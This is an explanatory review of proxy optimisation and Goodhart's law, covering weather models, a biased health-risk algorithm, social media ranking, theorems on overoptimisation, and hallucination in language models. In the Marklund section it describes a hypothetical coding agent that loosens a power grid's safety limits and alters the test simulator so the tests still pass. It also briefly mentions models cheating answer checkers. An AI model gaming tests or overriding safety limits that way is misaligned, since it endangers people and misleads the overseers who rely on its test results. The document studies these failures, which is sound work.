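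The first term is the cost of having the wrong strength, and the second is the cost of having features in the wrong places. Because *σ* multiplies the second term, a weaker forecast pays less for misplaced features. Their new cost removes this discount:

$$(\sigma-1)^2 + 2\max(\sigma^2,1)(1-\rho)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the cost is now 1.25 for a half-strength forecast and 1 for a full-strength one. The cost is applied separately at each scale, so that a model cannot offset small features that are too weak with large ones that are too strong.

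They trained GraphCast further on this cost, using the equivalent of about 26 days on one graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch. They then tested it on the weather of 2022, which they had kept out of the extra training.

The headline result is that the model's effective resolution, the finest scale at which its forecasts vary realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. However, the two figures come from different tests. The first is the scale at which the original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the energy of the real variations. The new model does not lose energy at small scales in this way, so its figure of 160 km instead marks the scale below which its longer forecasts vary too much.

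The results for storms are easier to interpret. In forecasts of tropical cyclones from the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made the storms too weak, and the bias grew with lead time. The new version made them about as strong as they are in its training data, where they are also somewhat too weak. The two versions predicted the cyclones' paths equally well. Five days ahead, both placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position, but only the new version gave it a realistic strength.

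Short-range rain forecasts got worse on the CRPS, which Subich and colleagues attribute to the way their cost function divides the weather into waves. Rain is often confined to a small area and is never negative, so waves describe it badly.

GraphCast also received the same extra training on squared error and on absolute error, to separate the effect of the new cost from the effect of more training. Forecasts started at different times were combined into ensembles and scored with the CRPS for four variables at three lead times. The model trained on absolute error scored best in eight of the twelve comparisons, and the model trained on the new cost scored best in the other four. For the large-scale pressure pattern at 7.5 days, more training on squared error produced about three-quarters of the new model's improvement. But the models trained on squared and absolute error still smoothed small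 features heavily, so a team choosing by these scores alone would usually have picked a model that blurs storms.

### Medical spending in place of medical need

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing support and appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to select which patients to consider. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

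The software took a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, and predicted the patient's total medical spending for the next year. It did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending automatically qualified for the programme, while those between the 55th and 97th were referred to their own doctor, who considered whether they should join.

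Obermeyer and colleagues compared these scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the 97th percentile of score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, kidney function and anaemia also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

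The software nevertheless predicted costs well, which was the task its makers had given it. Among patients in the top 5% of predicted risk, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059. A hospital that checked the predictions against actual spending would have found little sign of bias. The disparity arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but patients could still face other obstacles to care, such as transport, work, childcare or a lack of trust in doctors.

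If two patients are equally sick, an accurate prediction of spending gives a lower score to the one who receives less care. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

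### What changed when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new systems on the hospital's data, changing only the label, which is the quantity a system learns to predict. The three labels were total spending, avoidable spending on emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. For each system, the table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted risk.

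| Label | Share of all spending | Share of avoidable spending | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | **16.5%** | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending | 14.2% | **21.5%** | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | **14.8%** | 26.7% |

Each system was best at predicting the label it was trained on. Obermeyer and colleagues emphasise how similar the three are on the other measures, but the group chosen by predicted health has about 40% more of the chronic conditions than the group chosen by predicted spending, and nearly double the share of Black patients. Avoidable spending is a compromise for a hospital that cares about its budget. It is still an amount of money, but it is closer to what the programme can change, since these programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises.

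Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced future spending with an index that combined predicted health and predicted spending, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

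That figure measures who gets a high score and does not show that patients became healthier. The new label also has faults. A condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. The hospital also wants to help the patients who would benefit most, and assumes they are the ones with the greatest need. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

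### Engagement in place of what users want

Social media companies earn most of their money from advertising, so they want people to keep using their sites. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this goal is too general to determine which post a particular person should see next. The companies therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, shares and replies. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

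In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated the tweets from both lists in random order. Among other things, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, answering "yes", "indifferent" or "no".

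The table shows the difference between Twitter's ranking and the chronological list, in standard deviations of people's average answers for the chronological list.

| Measure | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
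| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Engagement ranking did slightly better than the chronological list at showing people tweets they wanted. It also made them somewhat happier, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious. The case against engagement as a proxy for what users want therefore rests mainly on political tweets, because people wanted the ones the ranking selected less than those in the chronological list. Engagement may be quite a good proxy for the company's advertising business. Twitter's own randomised tests had found that the ranking increased the time people spent on the site.

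The sample limits how far these results generalise. In their preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that people consented to take the survey 2,504 times, but only 1,730 of these attempts produced usable responses. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. The study measured reactions immediately after each tweet, and those reactions may fade. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of ranking on political hostility over periods of two weeks to three months.

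### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third list for each person from the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated. They kept the 10 the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this list contained less anger and less political hostility, and readers felt happier.

But the list was gentler mainly because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents, which accounted for almost all of the reduction in partisan tweets. Hostility in the tweets towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The list also didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking. If the intended outcome includes a well-informed public, stated preference may also be the wrong quantity to optimise.

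Milli and colleagues partly remedied the problem by putting tweets without political hostility first when several had the same rating. This greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side.

A platform would find this kind of ranking harder to build than the researchers did. They already had every participant's answer for every tweet, whereas a platform would have to predict most answers from a small number of surveys. It would also choose from far more than 20 tweets, which could change the effects of either ranking. The commercial obstacle may be smaller than it looks, since experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe that using survey answers in ranking can help to keep users.

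Another option is to keep optimising engagement but change which actions count towards it. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They asked users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those that X's ranking promoted. X therefore tended to promote posts expressing values its users held less strongly.

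The mismatch was larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, it was again clearly negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts people liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlations were only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Yet Twitter's published ranking code from 2023 gives the predicted probability of a reply up to 27 times the weight of the predicted probability of a like.

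Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop, in which people argue with posts they dislike and the ranking then shows them more posts like them. Their evidence is thin, because only 149 people contributed to the analysis of individual engagement and replies made up just 6.8% of engagement. A platform could test the idea by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and asking them whether they want the posts they now see.

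## When does optimising a proxy harder make the outcome worse?

Software that ranked patients by predicted spending would have picked the wrong patients however accurate its predictions were. Other proxies help at first and do harm only when a system optimises them too hard, which is called overoptimisation. This can happen when a proxy leaves out something people value, because the system may sacrifice it to score higher. It can also happen when a proxy measures the right thing with some error, because a search for high scores may find large errors instead of good outcomes. In both cases the harm depends on conditions that not every proxy meets.

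### Leaving something out when resources are scarce

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who asks a machine to improve the world but cannot list everything that matters. The person wants more of several features of the world, such as happiness and beauty. Each feature has a lowest possible level, and raising any of them uses up limited resources. The machine's proxy includes only some of the features and rises with each one it includes.

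Their first theorem shows that if a machine settles on the highest proxy score it can reach, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Suppose a missing feature were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little without affecting the score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the original score could not have been the highest.

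The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. The person values their sum, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. But the machine's proxy is happiness alone, so it ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. The table shows the machine's path from two starting points, assuming it leaves beauty unchanged until it runs out of spare resources.

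| Happiness | Beauty (starting from 3 and 3) | Total | Beauty (starting from 2 and 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | | | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3.58 | 3 | **6.58** | 2 | 5.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | **6** |
| 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

In both runs, the total rises while there are spare resources and falls once the machine has to take them from beauty. The loss is greatest in the last steps, where the final 0.25 of happiness uses up 2 units of beauty. A person who started with 3 of each ends up worse off. A person who started with 2 of each ends up slightly better off, but would have gained much more if the machine had stopped at 4.

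The theorem depends on the features competing for the same resources. If happiness could reach 4 and beauty could reach 3 independently of each other, a machine maximising happiness would have no reason to reduce beauty. A feature missing from the proxy may even be safe because the proxy depends on it. For example, a school judged on test scores has little reason to cut lunch if hungry pupils score badly.

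Leaving a feature out is also much worse here than giving it the wrong weight. If the proxy gave beauty half its proper weight, the machine would end with 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty. The total would be 6.47, only 0.17 below the best possible.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply their model to a recommendation system. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. In their simulation, the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, and optimising any two of the four features eventually brings the sum of all four below its starting value. Whether this happens depends on the starting point here too. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the system ends with 7.07 of each and a total of 14.1, compared with 20 for an even split across all four features.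 If it starts with 6 each of diversity and well-being and 2 each of revenue and engagement quality, the total falls from 16 to 14.1, but if it starts with only 1 each of revenue and engagement quality, the total rises slightly from 14.

### How much harm can omission do?

Suppose that beauty in Neth's example can fall to −10, with negative numbers representing ugliness. Lowering beauty below zero gains the machine almost nothing, because happiness can never exceed 4.32. The machine still lowers beauty to −10, which brings the total to −5.7. If beauty could fall further, the total would be even lower.

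Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that such harm has no limit under a compactness condition. Roughly, the condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states at or above that level do not extend forever in any direction. If it holds, the outcome will fall below any given level when the minimum for an omitted feature is low enough, whichever features the proxy includes. Otherwise, this is not guaranteed for at least one incomplete proxy.

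Neth gives an example of a safe proxy. Suppose *x* + *y* can be at most 5, the person values *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each extra unit of *y* means one less unit of *x* but is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises the value, wherever the floors are.

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough. The happiness example satisfies compactness, yet the machine that starts with happiness and beauty both at 2 improves the outcome, because beauty cannot fall below zero. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every scale of value that has a lowest point. If the person converts the total of happiness and beauty to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how states rank, the machine still ends up with no beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

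### Worse than the best, or worse than before?

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best state has at least one missing feature above its minimum. The machine drives every missing feature to its minimum, so it cannot reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some missing feature starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. The machine therefore eventually makes things worse than they were at the start.

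The happiness example always satisfies Minimal Balance, because the best state has a beauty value of 3.32. The highest total without any beauty is 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a starting state of 3 and 3, which totals 6, but not for one of 2 and 2, which totals 4.

| Start | Value at the start | Value at the proxy's optimum | Shortfall from the best state | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
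| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −1.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | +0.25 |

If someone could find and optimise the true objective instead of the proxy, the gain in this example would be 2.40, minus whatever it took to do so. If the only alternative to the proxy is to do nothing, the last column shows whether optimising the proxy is worthwhile.

A person can check Minimal Balance by knowing which states are best, and Actual Balance by knowing which states are worse than the present one. Neither condition requires exact numbers for how good each state is.

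Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since the first theorem already shows that the machine will reduce the missing feature to its minimum. It is still useful because people can check it before they start. Neth finds the assumption plausible because the world is already fairly well rounded. For example, a university department whose papers have some significance would be worse off if they had none, however many it published. This argument is stronger for an institution that already functions than for a system that starts out useless, such as an untrained network, where even a lopsided improvement may be worth having.

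All these results describe where the machine ends up, and Neth acknowledges that they do not show how quickly it gets there. He still draws broad conclusions, for instance that policies that aim only to raise gross domestic product (GDP) can fail in this way. But no government can push GDP to its physical maximum, and Neth notes that a lack of control may prevent proxies from failing. The theorems give a government reason to watch what its measure leaves out, but they do not show that any actual policy has gone too far.

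### Selecting for errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study proxies that contain errors. They write

$$M = G + \xi$$

where *M* is the measure, *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy between them. Suppose a firm hires people by test score, which is each applicant's ability plus an error. The top scorers tend to be able, but they also tend to be lucky, so the firm should expect their ability to be lower than their scores suggest.

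Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of ability and error, which are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same variance. Expected ability is then half the score, so the firm should still prefer the higher score. Selecting harder increases the amount by which the score overstates ability, but it never lowers the expected ability of the person selected. If both variances are 1, the top scorer out of 1,000 applicants has an expected ability of 2.3, and the top scorer out of a million has 3.4.

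This changes when very large errors are more common. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The table compares three kinds of independent error with the same standard deviation, 0.087. In each case, score and ability have a correlation of 0.96 across all applicants. With power-law errors, the chance of an error larger than *x* falls in proportion to 1/*x*³, much more slowly than with the other two kinds.

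| Applicants selected | Expected ability: normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | **0.92** |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | **0.98** | 0.91 | 0.55 |

To reach the same score, an applicant with an ability of 1 needs an error one point smaller than an applicant with an ability of 0. With normal errors, this advantage grows as the score rises. With exponential errors it stays the same, so beyond a certain point harder selection makes no difference. With power-law errors it shrinks towards zero. An error above 99 is only 3% more likely than an error above 100, so the firm learns almost nothing about ability from a score of 100.

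With power-law errors, the expected ability falls back to 0.5, the average for all applicants. It cannot fall below that average with any kind of independent error, because higher ability never reduces an applicant's chance of passing a threshold. Overoptimisation can therefore erase everything the firm gained from moderate selection, but it cannot leave the firm worse off than hiring at random.

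El-Mhamdi and Hoang are too cautious when they suggest that, with a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Their formulas use a variance of 1 for a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the correct variance is 1/12. With that correction, the firm can keep gaining by selecting more strictly, down to about the top 14% if the errors are exponential and without limit if they are normal.

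They also consider goals that can take extreme values, as the value of inventions might. If both the goal and the discrepancy follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores are an excellent guide to the goal. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation among the highest scores eventually turns negative. The system's builder therefore needs to know whether extreme errors are more common than extremely good outcomes, which a small test will not show. In the hiring example, a trial with 100 applicants would probably look much the same for all three kinds of error.

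El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger by simulating a user whose tastes drift towards whatever a recommendation system shows. They selected from 100,000 versions of the system using a measure of satisfaction that gave the user's original taste ten times its true weight. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction, but the version that scored highest on it, at 61,099, had a true satisfaction of 986. The highest true satisfaction of any version was 56,539. They do not regard this as compelling evidence about real systems. Their formula for satisfaction also makes extreme values likely, because one nearly perfect recommendation can outweigh the other 99.

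### When the worst candidates have the largest errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. For normal distributions, let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the discrepancy and *c* their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When the firm selects only scores above a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately

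$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

The numerator, *a* + *c*, is the covariance between the goal and the measure. If the distributions are normal, selecting harder on any measure that is positively correlated with the goal therefore keeps helping the firm. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees a positive correlation.

In their other example, the discrepancy between score and goal follows a power law and tends to be largest when the goal is lowest. The goal averages 1 and cannot fall below zero. In one version, about 1 candidate in 400 scores above 20, and the expected goal among these candidates is only 0.0025. Almost no candidates with an ordinary goal value have a discrepancy large enough to score that high, so nearly all those that do have a goal value near zero. Selecting by score is therefore far worse than choosing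 at random, and selecting harder brings the expected goal closer to zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the expected goal falls without limit as the proxy is optimised harder. The discrepancy between proxy and goal averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, so an auditor who checked only those two statistics would find nothing wrong.

These examples prove that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. They resemble cases where whatever makes a candidate bad also inflates its score, as when the least able applicants cheat the most. Leaving a value out of the proxy can have the same effect. In the happiness example, the discrepancy is happiness minus the total, or −*y*, so it grows as the machine takes resources away from beauty.

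The two papers use "weak" and "strong" differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between goal and measure among the top scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the expected goal as selection gets harder:

- **Benign:** the correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still rises to its maximum.
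- **Weak:** the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- **Strong:** the expected goal falls to its minimum.

| Discrepancy | Expected goal under ever harder selection | 2024 name | 2025 name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Exponential, independent (limited goal) | Levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Power-law, independent (limited goal) | Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
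| Power-law, largest for the worst candidates | Falls to its minimum, or without limit | Infinite, if there is no minimum | Strong |

The 2025 names are more useful for deciding whether to optimise a proxy, because they depend on what happens to the goal. But "weak" then covers both cases where further optimisation stops improving the goal and cases where it undoes all the earlier improvement.

### Four kinds of failure

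Manheim and Garrabrant divide the failures of proxies into four kinds:

- **Regressional:** selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as when the firm hires lucky applicants.
- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to extreme cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit.
- **Causal:** acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal, as in rationing wedding rings to reduce births.
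- **Adversarial:** other people or systems pursue goals of their own, as when people alter their data to raise a published score.

Selection with normal errors is a case of regressional failure. Power-law errors are harder to classify, because the formula is the same but the damage appears only at extreme scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and suggests that Bayesian statistics can deal with regressional failure. A firm that knew the exact distribution of errors could work out that applicants in the top 10% were better choices than those at the very top. In practice, it would have to estimate the chance of errors larger than any it had seen, which is extrapolation.

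Omission is partly extremal, because the relationship between happiness and the total changes when spare resources run out. It is also causal, because the machine itself takes resources away from beauty. Someone who merely chose the happiest of several existing towns might well find that it was also beautiful.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be very useful, and that regressional failure does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, since optimising harder never makes the outcome worse when the errors are normally distributed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured overoptimisation in trained models, still uses the taxonomy's categories to interpret its results. It warns that its findings may not hold for models capable of manipulating the proxy.

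### Does a fixed goal lead a capable system to catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal tends to cause catastrophe. They consider consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the system brings it about. The designer has a true reward in mind but gives the system a proxy. The system knows how its environment works and chooses the course of action with the highest expected proxy reward.

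They imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but could not list every possible trick in advance.

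They define catastrophe relative to two cases. A robot with an untrained network has no information about its surroundings or its designer's wishes, so it falls over and does little harm. A highly capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal. A system's performance is catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold somewhere between the rewards in these two cases. The word is milder here than in ordinary use, because if the threshold is near the top of this range, a system can count as catastrophic for doing slightly worse than the untrained robot.

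The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the system is to avoid catastrophe:

$$I(r^{*};\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D\big(V^{\dagger}\,\|\,\bar V+\bar\sigma/2\big)$$

The left-hand side is how many bits of information the proxy *r̂* carries about the true reward *r\**. *V*† is the safety threshold, and *V̄* and *σ̄* are the average and standard deviation of the true reward when a capable system pursues the best goal chosen without any knowledge of the designer's wishes. *D* measures the distance between the threshold and this low baseline. *p*_att is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for the outcome where that chance is highest.

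The factor 1/*p*_att appears because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes are attainable. Suppose 1 outcome in 100 is safe and 1 in 1,000 is attainable. The system goes down the proxy's ranking until it finds an outcome it can attain, which takes about 1,000 steps on average. The designer therefore has to put safe outcomes in most of the first thousand or so places, whereas a random ranking would put a safe outcome in each place only 1% of the time.

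The theorem assumes that the designer fixes the proxy before the system learns about its environment. It also assumes that each outcome's true value is independent of every other's, and that these values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. Both assumptions about value are doubtful, because similar outcomes usually have similar values, and people have spent centuries making good outcomes, such as a working electricity supply, easier to attain.

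Even with these assumptions, the required information can be modest. With a threshold of 0.5, a low baseline of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million best chance of attaining any outcome, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photo files.

Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for their coding agent because they suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But the bound counts the information needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which comes to terabytes only if fewer than one outcome in 2 to the power of several trillion is safe. Safe outcomes could be that rare if an outcome is a complete recording of everything the system observes, since nearly all possible recordings are meaningless noise. But a designer could exclude the noise with a short description,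 because the values of noise recordings are not independent of one another.

Their second theorem partly addresses this by grouping outcomes so that those in the same group have the same value and the values of different groups are independent. The same bound holds, with *p*_att now the chance of attaining at least one outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance may be no higher than for a single outcome, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. If they are not, the bound can become much smaller. If a group has 5,000 outcomes, each independently attainable with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one is attainable is over 99%, so the factor drops from 1,000 to about 1. For the grid, "the lights stay on and the safety limits stay in place" describes a very large group of outcomes, and human operators attain one of them on most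 days.

Marklund and colleagues claim in their abstract that their results apply to any objective that modern industrial methods produce. The theorems do allow the designer to construct the reward in any way, including by learning it from human choices. But Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then freeze the system, and that the frozen system does not explicitly optimise a reward while people are using it. They leave open whether it might behave as though it did. The theorems also do not cover a proxy that the designer keeps updating while the system is running.

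Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, concerns a system that must stay fairly close to the behaviour of the best uninformed systems. If some of these uninformed systems are better than others in the actual environment, then however little information the designer can supply, some proxy and some amount of optimisation pressure will produce a better result than the uninformed systems achieve on average. The theorem gives the designer no way to find this amount and does not guarantee a large improvement.

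## Do language models trained on proxies do well at what they are used for?

Developers train and judge a language model on several proxies before anyone uses it. They first train it to predict text. They then usually train it to score well with a reward model, which imitates human preferences, or with a program that checks its answers. They also compare it with other models on standard tests called benchmarks. These proxies have helped to make models useful, but each can favour behaviour that users don't want. Text prediction favours stating facts even when the model hasn't learned them, and accuracy scores favour guessing. Training with a reward model may improve answers only up to a point. If a model cheats the program that checks its answers, its score can become almost impossible to interpret.

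### Predicting the next word

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a text *x* gives the probability of the whole text, *p̂(x)*. The first stage of training, called pretraining, minimises the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

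$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,[-\log \hat p(x)]$$

where *p* is the distribution of the training text. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each token adds its own cost. Using natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that it gave a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. If there were only two possible tokens, this would be the logistic loss used to train classifiers.

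A language model reaches the lowest possible loss by imitating its training text perfectly. Imitation is a good proxy for much of what people want from a model. Kalai and colleagues note that models seldom make mistakes about spelling or about facts that the training text often repeats, such as Einstein's birthday. The proxy is worse for facts that the text mentions once or not at all.

Suppose that 80% of the mentions of an obscure person's birthday in the training text give the correct date, and the other 20% say that nobody knows it. The table compares three possible models. The last two have not learned the date, so they treat all 365 days as equally likely.

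| Model | Loss | Says "I don't know" | Gives a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the date, imitates the text | 0.50 | 20% | 0% |
| Has not learned the date, imitates the text | 5.22 | 20% | 80% |
| Has not learned the date, nearly always abstains | 8.41 | 99% | 1% |

The loss correctly gives the top rank to the model that has learned the date. But it ranks the model that is wrong 80% of the time above the one that nearly always abstains, because the training text contains far more dates than admissions of ignorance. Every statement in that text was true, so cleaning the data would not help.

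Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this result by turning the language model into a classifier. The classifier has to tell valid texts from errors, in a test where half the cases are training texts and half are random errors. It calls a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

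Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the share of test cases that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |*V*| is the number of valid texts. The last term, *δ*, measures poor calibration as the gap between how often the model produces texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training data.

For the second model in the table, the classifier gets 40% of cases wrong and *δ* is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 79.5%, and the actual rate is 79.8%. The third model's classifier is just as bad, but the model outputs "I don't know" 99% of the time, while the phrase appears in the text only 20% of the time. Its *δ* is therefore 0.79, which lowers the bound to almost zero. Cross-entropy training tends to remove such a gap, because if *δ* is not zero, scaling the probabilities of the texts above the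 threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

Kalai and colleagues estimate that, for facts that follow no pattern, a newly pretrained model's error rate is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This estimate is a little too strong for small datasets, because the theorem behind it subtracts a correction, which is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples but only 1.5 points for 100 million.

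Some mistakes have other causes. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets the right answer, one. Models read tokens instead of letters, so counting letters is hard for them even when the training text contains everything they need. Models also often invent references to books and articles, although most real references appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

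More training of a similar kind does not always help. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In that study, fine-tuning on new information at first reduced the rate of false statements but later increased it.

False statements are still avoidable. A system with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would be very bad at predicting text. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's plain-language summary of the research, likewise says that language models can abstain when they are uncertain. Training after pretraining therefore has to move the model away from pure imitation.

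### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Those later stages have reduced false statements, but developers still choose between models partly by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.25 − 0.75 × 3 = −2 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

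If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a model with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* when it guesses. This is positive when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guess at 25% confidence | Guess at 60% | Guess at 90% | Worth answering above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.50 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% |
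| 3 | −2.00 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.50 | −3.00 | 0.00 | 90% |

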